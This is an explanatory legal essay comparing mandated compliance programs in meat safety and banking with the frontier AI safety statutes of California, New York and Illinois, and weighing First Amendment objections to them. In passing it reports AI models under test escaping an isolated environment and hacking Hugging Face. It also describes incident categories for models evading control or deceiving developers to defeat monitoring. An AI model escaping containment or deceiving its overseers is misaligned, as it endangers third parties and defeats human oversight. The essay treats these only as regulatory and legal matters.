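# Mandated compliance programs in regulated industries as precedent for frontier AI safety duties

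## What a compliance program is, and when free-speech law applies to one

A compliance program is a set of written policies, controls, records and reviews that a law requires a firm to adopt and follow. American law requires such programs of banks, investment advisers, hospitals, chemical plants, nuclear plants, telephone carriers and makers of medical devices, and firms have rarely challenged the duty as a burden on their speech. California, New York and Illinois now similarly require the largest developers of artificial intelligence to have a written safety and security protocol, or frontier AI framework. Some developers argue that such laws force them to speak, which the First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution restricts. Judging that claim requires knowing why legislatures regulate firms through the firms' own paperwork and how American courts analyze free-speech objections.

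### Regulating the plan

Most safety rules regulate either a firm's actions or its outputs. A technology-based rule can require a factory to install a certain filter, while a performance-based rule can cap the factory's pollution and let it decide how to meet the cap. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes a third type, which applies when the firm is planning. Under management-based regulation, the government requires the firm to make internal rules that serve a public goal, and sets criteria for what those rules must address. Typical criteria include identifying hazards, choosing measures against them, monitoring and correcting problems, training employees, and evaluating the system as a whole.

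In 1996 the U.S. Department of Agriculture ordered meat and poultry plants to adopt a compliance program called HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points). Each plant charts its process and lists what could contaminate the food at each stage. It then picks the points where it can remove or reduce a hazard, sets a limit for each, decides how often to check, and writes down what it will do when a check fails. It keeps records throughout. Federal inspectors may read the plan and all its records, and may take their own samples. They do not approve the plan in advance, but a plant breaks the law if its plan falls short of the rule's criteria or if it ships spoiled meat.

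Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach makes most sense under two conditions: the government cannot easily measure the harm, and firms differ too much, or change too fast, for any one technology to suit them all. Meat inspectors used to rely on sight and smell, which do not detect microbes. Laboratory tests do, but a plant must sometimes ship the meat before the results arrive. At a chemical plant the bad outcome is a rare accident, and no simple test can rule one out. Firms differ even within a narrow trade. When the Food and Drug Administration wrote its rule for fruit juice, it observed that no two processors used the same combination of ingredients, technique and building. In such industries the firm knows far more than the regulator about how things go wrong, so the legislature assigns the analysis to the firm.

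That party also has reasons to do the job badly, which Coglianese and Lazer illustrate with a simple model. Let *C* be the cost of planning and *M* the payoff to the firm from carrying out its plan, which the firm learns only after planning. An unregulated firm plans if the expected payoff E(*M*) exceeds *C*, and carries out the plan if *M* is above zero. Suppose planning has a 10% chance of revealing a change that saves $1 million. Then E(*M*) is $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that planning reveals a measure that benefits only the public, which the regulator will force the firm to adopt at a cost of $2 million. E(*M*) becomes 0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million, or −$100,000, so the firm will choose not to plan. A law that only enforces voluntary plans can therefore lead firms to make fewer of them.

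For this reason many statutes impose separate duties to plan and to follow the plan, and Coglianese and Lazer think most industries need both. One exception is Massachusetts, which requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less but not to carry it out. About 80% of the facilities in one survey reported completing at least some of the projects they had identified.

Regulators require records and inspections because the firm holds the information, but these checks work unevenly. In the early years of HACCP, the Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors once a year. On about half of those visits, the product line chosen for inspection was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. After three years, most processors still had plans that broke the rule. The Department of Agriculture had staff in every meat plant, but they could not judge whether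 a plan was well designed. Coglianese and Lazer also point out that a firm's expertise is most valuable for hazards that outsiders would miss, which are also the ones a firm can most easily leave out of its plan. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, concluded that such strategies can yield useful results, though not reliably enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

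Every step of such a program produces documents, but their purposes vary. A legislature may require a document because it wants the public to have the information, or because it wants managers to confront a risk, in which case the document is a by-product of the analysis. Coglianese and Lazer draw this distinction to classify regulations, not to address the First Amendment. It matters there too, because courts are warier of laws that make someone address the public than of laws that make someone do something and keep records of it.

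### Coverage, and conduct carried out in words

Coverage is the question of whether the First Amendment applies to a rule at all, which is separate from whether the rule survives First Amendment review. Contract law and the ban on price-fixing attach consequences to words, but courts do not ordinarily subject either to a free-speech test. Judges have often treated securities regulation the same way. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights, Inc.* (*FAIR*, 2006) gives the example of a man who announces that he will refuse to pay income tax to show his disapproval of the tax authorities. The announcement is speech, but it does not turn the refusal into speech, so the tax code does not have to be justified under the First Amendment.

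That illustration reflects an older principle, which the Court stated in *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949). A state may outlaw a course of conduct even if people have "initiated, evidenced, or carried out" that conduct by means of language. According to Quimbee's published summary of the case, a union of ice peddlers in Kansas City pressed the city's wholesalers to supply only union members. The union picketed a wholesaler that refused, and argued that picketing was speech. The Court upheld an order against the picketing because the agreement the union wanted was an illegal restraint of trade. In *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Association* (1978), the Court applied similar reasoning to a profession, upholding Ohio's discipline of a lawyer who had solicited accident victims in person. Although he solicited them by talking, Ohio was regulating how lawyers get clients.

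*FAIR* is the most useful of the three cases for compliance programs because it extended this line from bans to affirmative duties. Some law schools restricted military recruiters over the military's policy on homosexuality. Congress responded by withdrawing certain federal funds from any university that gave military recruiters less access than other employers. The schools complained that they would have to send e-mails and post notices for the Army. The U.S. Supreme Court called this compelled speech "plainly incidental" to a rule about conduct. The Court compared the rule to a ban on racial discrimination in hiring, which makes an employer take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only" but which nobody would analyze as a regulation of signs. Lawyers use the term "incidental burden" for an effect on speech caused by a rule aimed at conduct.

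Two details limit how far a regulator can rely on the case. First, the Court accepted that compelled statements of fact are subject to First Amendment scrutiny before finding the burden on speech incidental. Second, Congress did not dictate the wording of the e-mails, and it required a school to send them for the Army only if the school sent them for other employers.

Some conduct counts as expression. Burning a flag in protest conveys a message by itself. Moving a recruiter's interviews to another part of campus does not, because an onlooker could not tell whether the law school was protesting or had run out of rooms. If conduct is inherently expressive, a court applies the intermediate test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), which upholds a neutral rule if it serves a substantial interest that the government would achieve less effectively without it. For ordinary conduct, the government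 only has to show that the rule is rationally connected to a legitimate aim.

The U.S. Supreme Court tightened the conduct principle in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Colorado had forbidden licensed counselors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and defended the law as a regulation of treatment that affected speech only incidentally. Kaley Chiles, a counselor, used only talk, with no drugs or physical techniques. Eight justices held that the law, as applied to her, regulated speech and favored one viewpoint. A state can no longer defend a restriction on speech by showing that its law mostly concerns conduct. A court must now decide whether the law restricts speech only because that speech is integrally related to unlawful conduct, or restricts expressive conduct only for reasons unrelated to its message, as when a ban on outdoor fires is applied to flag burning.

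NetChoice, a technology trade group that challenges state internet laws, reads the ruling in *Chiles* as the end of a "labeling game" in which states call speech conduct. That is a fair reading on labels, but it is less clear how far the ruling applies to a duty to keep a compliance program. Both of the Court's questions concern laws that restrict speech, while a compliance mandate requires a document and leaves the firm free to say what it likes elsewhere. Colorado's law also favored one viewpoint. According to CAFE, a legal commentary outlet, Justice Kagan suggested in her concurrence that a law based on content but neutral as to viewpoint might not face the strictest test. A rule that a firm must analyze fire risk dictates the topic without requiring the firm to express a particular opinion about it.

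### Duties to speak

Compelled speech is expression that the government requires of someone who would rather stay silent or say something else. The leading case is *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), in which the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring schoolchildren to salute the flag and recite the Pledge of Allegiance. The rule required children to profess a belief and did not regulate any separate conduct.

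In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the principle to a regulated trade. California required licensed clinics whose main purpose was family planning or pregnancy care to give clients a state-drafted notice, in thirteen languages in Los Angeles County. The notice said that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion, and gave a telephone number. Many of the clinics existed to dissuade women from abortion. They asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks a law while the case proceeds, based on who is likely to win. The Court held that the notice altered the content of the clinics' own speech and that the law was probably unconstitutional. It also refused to recognize "professional speech" as a separate category with weaker protection, so a state cannot weaken that protection by requiring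 a license.

The Court distinguished California's notice from informed consent. The law compels doctors to tell patients certain things before operating, but the Court has treated that duty as part of regulating medicine. Clinics, by contrast, had to give California's notice to every client, whether or not anyone sought or performed a medical procedure.

For compliance programs, much depends on that link to a regulated activity. A chemical plant writes a hazard analysis because it handles dangerous chemicals, and the state may regulate the handling directly. In that respect the analysis resembles a consent form, but it contains the firm's own judgments about what might go wrong, whereas a consent form recites mostly settled facts. A required document looks more like the clinic notice when it is less closely tied to the activity that justifies it, or when it has the firm address the public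 in words the state has chosen. Recent rulings against laws that make companies publish risk reports rest largely on this difference.

### Commercial speech and the tests

If a court concludes that a rule regulates speech as such, it must then decide whether the speech is commercial, because that determines which test applies. Commercial speech proposes a transaction or is closely tied to one; advertising is the standard case. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, note that courts disagree about how far the category extends beyond advertising.

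Outside commercial speech, courts by default apply strict scrutiny to laws that regulate speech based on its content. The government must prove that such a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A town that allows yard signs about baseball but not about elections would face this test and almost certainly lose. Courts apply a somewhat milder standard, exacting scrutiny, to laws that force people to reveal their associations, such as a law requiring charities to disclose their donors. These laws must be substantially related to an important government interest and narrowly tailored to it.

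Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to restrictions on commercial speech, using the test from *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about a ban on advertising by electric utilities. The government must have a substantial interest, and the rule must directly advance that interest without being more extensive than necessary. A typical example is a limit on where liquor stores may put up billboards, which a court could uphold or strike down.

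The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this. Under *Zauderer*, the government can compel a commercial disclosure if it is purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to the state's interest, and not unduly burdensome. Country-of-origin labels on meat usually pass this test.

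*NIFLA* applied each of those conditions strictly. The U.S. Supreme Court found that the licensed clinics' notice did not qualify because abortion is a controversial subject. The notice for unlicensed centers failed even assuming *Zauderer* applied, because California had shown only a hypothetical need for it and required it in large type at the entrance and in every advertisement. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that judges have since disagreed about what counts as controversy. The federal appeals court for the western states upheld a city's warning about radiation from cell phones carried in a pocket, but courts have struck down warnings that acrylamide and glyphosate may cause cancer, because scientists dispute the risk. Some judges would limit *Zauderer* to correcting deceptive advertising.

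An internal hazard plan sells nothing, so a court that treated it as speech might well find it noncommercial and apply strict scrutiny, a harsher test than it would apply to an advertisement. Much therefore depends on whether a judge sees the duty to write the plan as a duty to speak, as a firm's lawyers would argue, or sees the writing as incidental to conduct, as a state's lawyers would argue.

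The answer need not be the same for a whole program, because a compliance mandate bundles several duties:

- records and reports to the government, such as banks make about their customers' transactions;
- written policies that the firm must follow;
- security safeguards for sensitive data and systems;
- hazard analysis;
- secrecy, where a law requires a plan and limits who may read it;
- built-in capabilities, such as a telephone network's ability to carry out a wiretap;
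- design files, which record how a maker designed and tested a product;
- inspection of all of these by the regulator;
- publication.

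## What California, New York and Illinois require of frontier AI developers

The three state laws share most of their wording because New York and Illinois started from California's. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's legislature had already passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), but Governor Kathy Hochul thought its duties too vague. City & State New York (2025) reported that she opened negotiations with a text nearly identical to California's and that legislators agreed to what was effectively a rewrite. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial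 Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026.

The two earlier states, California and New York, both dropped stronger duties before settling on their current laws. California's SB 53 is the successor to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what the new bill left out, including yearly outside audits and a duty to be able to shut a model down. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* notes that New York's first text prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". New York based its rewrite on California's law, which contains no such ban.

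### Which developers the laws cover

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Later adjustments count toward the total, so a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations in its first training run and 3 × 10^25 in fine-tuning qualifies. In California and Illinois, anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer, and a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York uses the same compute threshold, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*, and the same revenue test, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The law firm Akerman estimates that perhaps a dozen companies meet the Illinois thresholds, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

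Most of the duties apply only to large developers. In California, a smaller frontier developer must still publish a basic report on each new model, report serious incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the state cannot fine a smaller one under the act for ignoring these duties. The Illinois penalty section has the same gap.

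Both states also define catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
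- by evading the control of its developer or user.

Information available elsewhere in much the same form does not count. Biased hiring tools, defamatory answers and a chatbot's effect on one vulnerable user fall outside the definition, however serious they are.

### A standard the developer writes for itself

The central duty is the same in all three states. In the words of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same verbs. In California and Illinois the framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics:

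- using national and international standards and industry best practices;
- setting thresholds for deciding when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing against them;
- applying safeguards in light of the results;
- reviewing tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house;
- using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework;
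- protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) from theft or tampering;
- responding to critical safety incidents;
- internal governance;
- managing risk from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

These topics resemble the criteria that a meat plant's hazard plan must meet, but the AI laws require developers only to describe their "approach" to each. The laws do not set the threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous or how strong a safeguard must be, and no official approves the framework. However, the state can fine a developer for departing from the framework it has adopted.

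A developer that makes specific safety commitments can bear more legal risk than one that makes vague ones. For example, a developer might promise that two outside laboratories will test every new model before release. If it then uses only one, it has broken its framework and owes a penalty of up to $1 million in California. If it had promised only to "consider external testing where appropriate", a violation would be hard to prove. The prospect of enforcement therefore discourages careful planning, as in Coglianese and Lazer's model.

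Several provisions discourage vague frameworks. Each developer's framework is public, so outsiders can compare them. A developer must review its framework yearly and, after a material change, publish the new text and a justification. But it has 30 days to publish them, so it apparently could relax a rule, release a model under the new one and publish the change afterward. California's Attorney General could also argue that an empty framework is not the "compliant document" that SB 53 requires, though it is unclear how much detail a framework needs to comply.

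These statutes also lack a backstop like the meat rule's separate ban on shipping spoiled meat. A developer that publishes a weak framework on all ten topics, follows it and describes it honestly appears to have met its duties under SB 53, even if its model turns out to be dangerous. New York abandoned a ban on unreasonably risky releases that would have set a similar limit.

Both sides of the free-speech argument can use the fact that developers write their own standards. The state can point out that it doesn't supply the message, unlike California in the clinic-notice case, and that it punishes developers for failing to do what they promised. Developers can reply that the frameworks contain their own judgments about disputed risks, and that the law requires them to publish those judgments.

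### What goes to the public and what goes to the state

A frontier developer in California must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. Every report must include basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It may put all this in the system card, the technical document that developers often publish with a model. Illinois has the same rule and also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable.

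A developer may redact parts of these documents if it needs to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, and keep the full version for five years. Illinois copied this provision almost word for word.

A developer does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only in-house, because neither statute counts in-house use as deployment. A company could run a powerful unreleased model on its own code and servers for months without publishing anything about it. SB 53 does require a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The summaries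 are exempt from the state's public records law, and only officials with a specific need may read them. Illinois requires the same summaries and also keeps them from the public.

Incident reports also go to the state in confidence. Both statutes recognize four kinds of critical safety incident: unauthorized access to model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that comes to pass, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer to defeat controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Developers have 15 days from discovery to report an incident in California. In Illinois they have 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, and eWEEK reports a 72-hour deadline for New York. If there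 is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California and Illinois require the developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Starting in 2027, California will publish a yearly report on incidents without naming developers.

New York and Illinois add a filing duty that California lacks. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. In Illinois, the statement names the company's owners, offices and contacts, and the developer pays a share of the cost of running the program. New York's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) also requires a payment. The filing duty works somewhat like a business registration, and it is probably the duty in the three laws least likely to face a free-speech challenge.

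The table sorts the main duties by where they are directed. An internal duty governs what the developer does inside the company.

| Duty | Directed to | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a framework | Internal | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |
| Publish the framework | Public | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |
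| Report critical safety incidents | State | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| File a disclosure statement | State | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed yearly |
| Undergo an outside audit | Internal, with a redacted report to the state and the public | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | n/a | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

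The statutes put the duties to publish and follow a framework in one sentence, but a court could treat them differently. SB 53's severability clause preserves the rest of the act if a court strikes down one provision and the remainder can still operate. If a court struck down the publication duty, California could argue that developers must still write and follow a framework. It would then have to explain how the Attorney General could detect a breach of a framework that nobody outside the company had seen.

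California and Illinois also protect employees who work on safety risks. Developers may not retaliate against them for reporting a serious danger or a violation to the authorities, and large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

### Audits and false statements

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls this the main difference from the other two laws. According to a State Assembly committee analysis, California's SB 53 would also have required outside audits, starting in 2030, but its sponsors dropped them to address opponents' concerns.

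The Illinois auditor must have experience with the safety of frontier models and no financial interest in the developer. The developer may not tie the auditor's payment to the result. The auditor may read everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can limit copying. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied and describes any material departures. Compliance includes following the developer's own framework, so the auditor checks whether the developer has kept the commitments it made there. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

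Akerman reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill and several trade associations opposed it. The Computer and Communications Industry Association objected that Illinois had no standards or qualified evaluators for such audits. The objection has merit, because an AI auditor in 2028 may have little to apply beyond the framework itself, whereas financial auditors apply detailed accounting rules. Illinois delayed the start of the audits until 2028, which gives auditors some time to develop methods.

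Unlike the rest of the program, the ban on false statements does not require anyone to say anything. In California and Illinois, a frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The ban covers a chief executive's interview as well as a required report, but it exempts statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

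The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large". Only the state attorney general may sue for the penalties in California and Illinois. New York gave rulemaking and enforcement power to its Department of Financial Services, which already regulates banks and insurers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The department can therefore fill in details that California's statute leaves to developers.

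### Enforcement so far

Only California's framework duty is in force, and in its first months it has led to an accusation but no known penalty. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under the company's framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the release broke OpenAI's own safety commitments. Fortune (2026) noted that those commitments had become binding under SB 53 the month before. Before 2026 such a complaint could have damaged OpenAI's reputation, but California had no frontier AI statute to enforce. Whether OpenAI broke the law would depend on what it promised in the framework it wrote.

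In California's largest case against a frontier developer, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. In July, OpenAI models under test had escaped an isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The suit alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested such models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The legal grounds are public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he objects to, according to the Associated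 Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

Neither those news accounts nor the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) mentions a claim under SB 53 or a First Amendment defense. On that evidence, the suit does not yet test whether a state may require a frontier AI framework. SB 53 might have been an awkward basis for the suit. Nobody has reported deaths or $1 billion in damage from the Hugging Face attack, so it would probably count as a critical safety incident only if the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The state could still have alleged that OpenAI departed from its framework, but each violation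 would have cost the company at most $1 million. A nuisance claim lets Bonta challenge how OpenAI ran its tests, whatever its framework promised. SB 53 allows this because it adds to a developer's duties under other laws without replacing them.

Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in September and complained in November that the company had not answered its detailed questions. The state evidently could not learn all it wanted to know from the confidential reports that SB 53 requires.

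Federal law could still displace all three statutes. Akerman wrote in June 2026 that no federal law on generative AI appeared imminent, but a December 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to work toward preemption, which would replace state rules with federal ones. Congress rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws in July 2025, according to *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, from the California Attorney General's Office.

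## Keeping records and reporting to the government: the Bank Secrecy Act

Some documents that the AI laws require, such as reports of critical safety incidents, go only to the state. Banks have filed reports of this kind for decades under the Bank Secrecy Act, which, despite its name, limits the secrecy of bank accounts. Congress passed the act in 1970 because some larger banks had stopped photocopying the checks they paid, which left investigators without evidence. Americans were also using foreign banks to evade taxes. The act lets the Secretary of the Treasury require records and reports that are highly useful in criminal, tax or regulatory investigations. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) now writes these rules.

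### One cash deposit

Suppose a house painter whose customers normally pay by check brings $12,000 in cash to his bank. His business is a company, so when the bank opened the account, it had to identify each person who owned 25% or more of the company and one person who controlled it (Holland & Knight, *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions*, 2026).

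Because the deposit exceeds $10,000, the bank must send FinCEN a currency transaction report within 15 days. The report names the painter and his company, describes the transaction and records what identification he showed. The deposit is legal, and the report is not an accusation. The bank keeps a copy for five years.

Suppose the painter hears about the report at the counter, takes back $3,000 and deposits $9,000. The bank doesn't have to file a currency report for that amount, but splitting a deposit to avoid a report is a crime called structuring, so the bank must consider filing a suspicious activity report. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* gives the thresholds: $5,000 or $25,000, depending on the suspected violation and whether the bank can identify a suspect, and no minimum if an insider is involved. The bank usually has 30 days to file, and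 it must explain in its own words what happened and why it looks suspicious. Unlike a currency report, which records the facts of a deposit over a fixed amount, a suspicious activity report requires the bank to make a judgment.

The bank's written anti-money-laundering program determines who does this work. The statute (31 U.S.C. 5318(h)) requires every program to have at least four elements:

- internal policies, procedures and controls;
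- a compliance officer;
- continuing training for employees;
- an independent audit.

FinCEN's regulation for banks (31 C.F.R. 1020.210) adds procedures for understanding customers and monitoring their accounts according to risk. In the painter's case, training should lead the teller to notice the withdrawn $3,000. The compliance officer then decides whether to file a report, and the auditor later checks whether similar cases reached the officer.

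The reports are most useful when analyzed together. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes a FinCEN analysis of 33,904 reports that identified about $12.7 billion in activity linked to suspected digital asset scams, a pattern no single bank could have seen. According to the same newsletter, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million in August 2026 for willful violations of the act, which is 125 times the maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53.

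### The program rule in 2026

FinCEN is trying to make the program duty less of a paperwork exercise. In April 2026 it proposed a new program rule, withdrew its 2024 proposal and took comments until June 9. According to Gibson Dunn's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution Programs* (2026), the proposal distinguishes between establishing a program and maintaining it. FinCEN wants to stop examiners from treating a lapse in daily practice as proof of a bad design, and to stop examiners and auditors from substituting their own judgment for a bank's reasonably designed program.

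The Federal Reserve did not join that proposal but issued a matching one in July. Its examiners would focus on "significant or systemic" failures and give less attention to "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones. In late October, Morrison Foerster still described the program rules as proposals. Treasury is also considering raising the dollar thresholds for both kinds of report, and in November FinCEN proposed easing the duty to identify a company's owners.

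If the agencies adopt the program rules, banks will have more of the discretion that the AI laws give developers. But a bank's discretion has firmer limits, because money laundering is a crime regardless of what the bank's program contains, and federal examiners can read the program and its supporting files.

### What *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* decided

In June 1972, the California Bankers Association (which represented 158 banks), Security National Bank, several bank customers, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), suing for itself and its members, asked a federal court in San Francisco to block the Bank Secrecy Act. A three-judge court upheld most of the act but struck down the domestic reporting provisions. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold those provisions too. Many of the claims failed for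 procedural reasons, as the table shows.

| Claim | Raised by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Recordkeeping burdens banks unreasonably (Fifth Amendment, due process) | Banks | Rejected on the merits |
| Recordkeeping amounts to seizing customers' papers (Fourth Amendment) | A bank, customers and the ACLU | Rejected on the merits |
| Recordkeeping forces self-incrimination (Fifth Amendment) | A bank and customers | Rejected on the merits |
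| Reports of foreign transactions are unreasonable searches (Fourth Amendment) | A bank, customers and the ACLU | Rejected on the merits |
| Reports of domestic cash transactions are unreasonable searches (Fourth Amendment) | Banks | Rejected on the merits |
| The same claim about domestic reports | Customers | No standing, because none alleged a cash transaction over $10,000 |
| Reports force self-incrimination (Fifth Amendment) | Customers | Premature |
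| Records and reports expose the ACLU's members and supporters (First Amendment) | ACLU | Premature |

The due process ruling is the most useful one for the AI laws. Earlier cases had let the government require records that helped it enforce another rule against the same business, such as a minimum wage. The banks argued that the Bank Secrecy Act regulated their customers and imposed no such rule on them. The Court replied that Congress could decide that records alone were enough. Banks were parties to the checks they had to copy, and the cost was modest. Bank of America had spent $392,000 complying with the copying rules in 1971, compared with yearly net income of more than $178 million.

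The AI laws likewise require paperwork without limiting how dangerous a model may be. After *Shultz*, a developer would struggle to argue that this alone violates due process. Under the First Amendment, however, a state that defends a required document as an incidental burden on speech, as the government did in *FAIR*, has to identify the conduct it is regulating, and the Court in *Shultz* did not decide whether a duty to keep records alone can supply that conduct.

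The Court decided even less about speech. The ACLU feared that the government could use bank records to identify its contributors. The Court answered that nobody had yet demanded those records, so it had no concrete dispute in which to weigh the government's interest against the ACLU's. The ACLU's challenge to the reporting requirements failed for a similar reason. In its complaint, it alleged only that it had accounts at a Wells Fargo office in San Francisco, and did not mention large cash transactions or foreign accounts. The bankers' association also invoked the First Amendment, but to protect bank customers' anonymity. Nobody asked the Court to decide whether requiring a bank to fill in a government form compels it to speak.

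Lawyers can easily overlook this because the Court ends its opinion by stating that the plaintiffs "failed to state a claim for relief under the First, Fourth, and Fifth Amendments". The Court limits that conclusion, in the same sentence, to the record in those appeals. It adds in a footnote that it is not implying that the claims it dismissed for lack of standing would have merit if someone else brought them. Although *Shultz* is good authority that the government may require a business to keep records, it therefore gives little support to the view that such a duty raises no free-speech problem.

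Justice Powell, joined by Justice Blackmun, voted with the majority but wrote that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise "substantial and difficult constitutional questions", because a person's transactions can reveal associations and beliefs. The majority had only four other votes, so it depended on theirs. The $10,000 threshold has not changed since 1974, when $10,000 was worth more than $60,000 in today's money, so inflation has greatly extended the reporting duty. FinCEN has also lowered the threshold in some places. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) describes an order that requires check cashers and similar businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more until March 2027.

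Three justices dissented. Justice Douglas wrote that "a person is defined by the checks he writes", and objected that the government had previously required records only to monitor the recordkeeper or his business. Justice Brennan thought Congress had given the Secretary too much power with too little guidance. Justice Marshall considered the copying a seizure, and he would have ruled for the ACLU on its First Amendment claim because the government had shown no need for a list of its contributors. He complained that the majority called customers' Fourth Amendment claims premature "until such time as they can be deemed too late". These objections mainly concern customers' privacy, so they apply less strongly to a developer's report on its own model, unless the report describes what a particular user typed.

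*Shultz* is further still from the modern compliance program. The Court reviewed rules that required copying records and reporting transactions above set dollar amounts. The case involved no duty to adopt policies, train staff or report suspicions in writing. Congress did not tell bank regulators to require written programs until 1986, and suspicious activity reports followed in the 1990s.

### Reports to the government as compelled speech

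A lower court decided the compelled-speech question two decades later, in a case about a similar cash report. Federal tax law requires any business that receives more than $10,000 in cash to identify the payer on a form it files with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Richard Sindel, a lawyer in Missouri, received $53,160 in cash for one client, "John Doe", and two payments of $10,000 for another, "Jane Doe". He filed the forms without the clients' names. The IRS demanded the names, and Sindel argued, among other things, that the form compelled him to speak.

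The Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Sindel* (1995) ordered him to name John Doe. (It excused him from naming Jane Doe because her details would have revealed a confidential communication.) The federal appeals court gave three reasons for rejecting the speech claim:

- Courts had found compelled speech only where the government made someone spread a particular political or ideological message, as with the flag salute in *Barnette*.
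- Justice Murphy's concurrence in *Barnette* recognized that people may have to speak when "essential operations of government" require it, as when a court compels a witness to testify.
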